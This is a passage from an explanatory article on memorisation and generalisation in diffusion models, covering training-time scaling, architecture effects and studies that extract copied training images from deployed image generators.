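The bound rules something out only when 8σ√d is below 1. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values, σ must be below about 0.0023 on the scale of the data. The case for ordinary image models therefore also depends on experiments. Farghly and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a million steps. As width increased, the networks generated poor images, then good new ones, then copies of training images. Test error fell and then rose, without the second descent that larger models can show in regression.

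Regression differs from denoising because its training data can leave some directions undetermined. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the shortest weight vector that fits the labels is zero in every direction in which the training inputs do not vary. This does little harm if those directions have little effect on the answer. In denoising, the added noise varies in every direction, so the loss determines the model everywhere.

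Suppose real images vary with variance 1 in some direction, but the training images happen not to vary in it. The linear denoiser that minimises the training loss treats everything in that direction as noise and removes it, whereas the correct denoiser would keep 99% of it at σ = 0.1. The squared error of the score in this direction is about 1/σ⁴ at low noise, or roughly 10,000 here. In kernel regression, the errors could be confined to narrow spikes that new inputs rarely hit, but a diffusion model has to be right throughout the region that generation passes through.

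### Memorisation takes time

Trained models can produce new images because they have not reached the minimum of the training loss. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured how long training takes to get close to it in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025). They trained networks with four million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, and generated 10,000 images at each of many points in training. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models.

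Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images began to appear after about 300 steps per image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 2.5 million for 8,192. Stopping between these two points avoids copying without losing quality, and the interval grows with the dataset. By these figures, with fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before quality stopped improving. Wider networks reached both points sooner, in proportion to their width.

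Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found that the time to memorisation also grows in proportion to the size of the dataset in much larger networks. They trained models with about 500 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. After 262,144 steps, between 1% (for the largest set) and 100% of the generated images were copies. When they stopped training the model on 16,384 images at the onset of memorisation, it produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4. They found the same relationship for a text diffusion model and for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a small set of images.

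The number of steps per image before copying begins depends heavily on the set-up. In the run with 16,384 images, copying began within 16 steps per image, compared with about 300 for Bonnaire and colleagues.

Favero and colleagues explain the proportionality with kernel regression. At low noise, the score of the training set equals the true score plus a correction around each training image that pulls nearby points towards it. Each correction affects only 1/n of the training data, so gradient descent learns it at a rate proportional to 1/n. The true score is common to all the images, and the time to learn it does not depend on n. In the hospital example, the shared prediction moved before the individual ones for the same reason. The argument gives a lower bound on the time to memorise, and experiments with small networks followed the predicted scaling.

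Larger training sets may delay memorisation simply because each image recurs less often. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using every image at every step, and larger sets still delayed memorisation in proportion to their size. Favero and colleagues found that batch size made almost no difference to the number of steps before memorisation. But Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found that this number fell in proportion as batch size increased from 16 to 128 CIFAR-10 images, as we would expect if repetition mattered. They do not discuss the conflict, so it remains unclear whether steps or passes through the data are the right measure of time.

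### What do models learn before they memorise?

Favero and colleagues trained two models on sets of 2,048 faces with no images in common and generated images from the same starting noise. Before memorisation, the models produced nearly identical faces, so they had evidently learned something about faces in general. Later, each model's images moved towards its own training set.

However, models can agree with each other without having learned the true distribution. Favero and colleagues also trained models on strings from an artificial grammar with five levels of rules, which takes about 10,000 strings to learn fully. Models trained on 1,024 strings learned the lower levels, but they obeyed the deepest rules only when they copied training strings. Before they began copying, two models trained on separate strings still gave very similar predictions. Stopping training early prevented copying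 but left both models with the same incomplete grammar.

FID can't show whether a model is copying its training data either. Marion and Wu measured the FID between generated images and both the training and test images, and found that the two distances stayed nearly equal throughout training, even after copying began. The training and test sets are so similar in distribution that a model close to one is close to the other. On CIFAR-10, both distances also fell, rose and fell again during training, which Marion and Wu could not explain.

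### Architecture, learning rate and noise levels

Many networks also cannot easily represent the memorising denoiser. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) study convolutional networks, which estimate each pixel from the patch around it, using the same rule everywhere in the image. The best denoiser under these restrictions is again a weighted average, but it compares patches instead of whole images, and a patch can match training patches from any position. Different parts of a new picture can therefore come from different training images, producing a mosaic that is not in the training set.

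After Kamb and Ganguli calibrated one setting that varies with the noise level, this formula closely predicted the outputs of trained networks, with a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96 on four image datasets. The result covers networks made only of convolutions. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the idea to discrete data and shows that the formula reduces to ordinary memorisation when the patch covers the whole image.

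The learning rate matters because gradient descent with a large step size cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) uses this to explain why large learning rates keep the learned score away from the one that memorises the training data, and small experiments show the learned score approaching the memorising one as the rate falls. In Marion and Wu's tests, higher rates delayed memorisation even after adjustment for step size, and also improved the best image quality reached before memorisation began. However, the theory describes the solution at the end of training, while these benefits appeared during training.

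Marion and Wu compared networks with 3 million to 201 million parameters and found that larger ones memorised sooner, but reached better quality before they did so. Limiting the number of parameters to prevent copying would therefore make the images worse.

Most diffusion models use one network for all noise levels, so its output tends to change smoothly with the noise level. Farghly and colleagues show that, at low noise, a linear model forced to give the same score at every noise level behaves as if it had an L2 penalty. They also trained a network without giving it the noise level as an input. As they widened the range of noise levels in training, the network's training error at the lowest level rose, while its test error there fell and then rose. Some sharing between noise levels helps, but too much prevents the network from fitting the true score.

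### Copies in deployed models

Commercial models still memorise some images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. The study generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. It flagged a likely copy if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, because different starting noise normally gives different pictures. A strict distance measure confirmed 94 copies, and inspection by eye raised the count to 109.

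That is about one caption in 3,200, and the search covered only the images most likely to be memorised. The model may have stored more images than the search found, since the search covered few of the training images and used only one kind of attack. In a separate test of models trained on CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues recovered 1,280 training images from about a million generated ones.

The effect of duplication fits the kernel argument. If an image occurs k times, its correction affects k/n of the training data, so we would expect the model to learn it about k times as fast. Marion and Wu consider the absence of widespread memorisation largely explained, because on large datasets it would begin only after more training than any reasonable budget allows. At 300 steps per image, a dataset of 160 million images would need 48 billion steps to reach that point. However, this estimate extrapolates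 to a dataset about 5,000 times larger than any that Bonnaire and colleagues tested. An image with thousands of copies could also be memorised far sooner.

Removing duplicates from the training data does not prevent all copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4. Some newer systems trained on de-duplicated data still reproduced "template verbatims", which match a training image except in certain regions.

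Ordinary sampling can also miss memorised images. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it without a prompt. In a run of 10,000 cycles, the picture showed a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then a room with a white couch. Both rooms match shop templates that recur across the web with different artwork on the walls. The model kept restoring the furniture even after noise had almost completely corrupted the picture, while the artwork changed from cycle to cycle.
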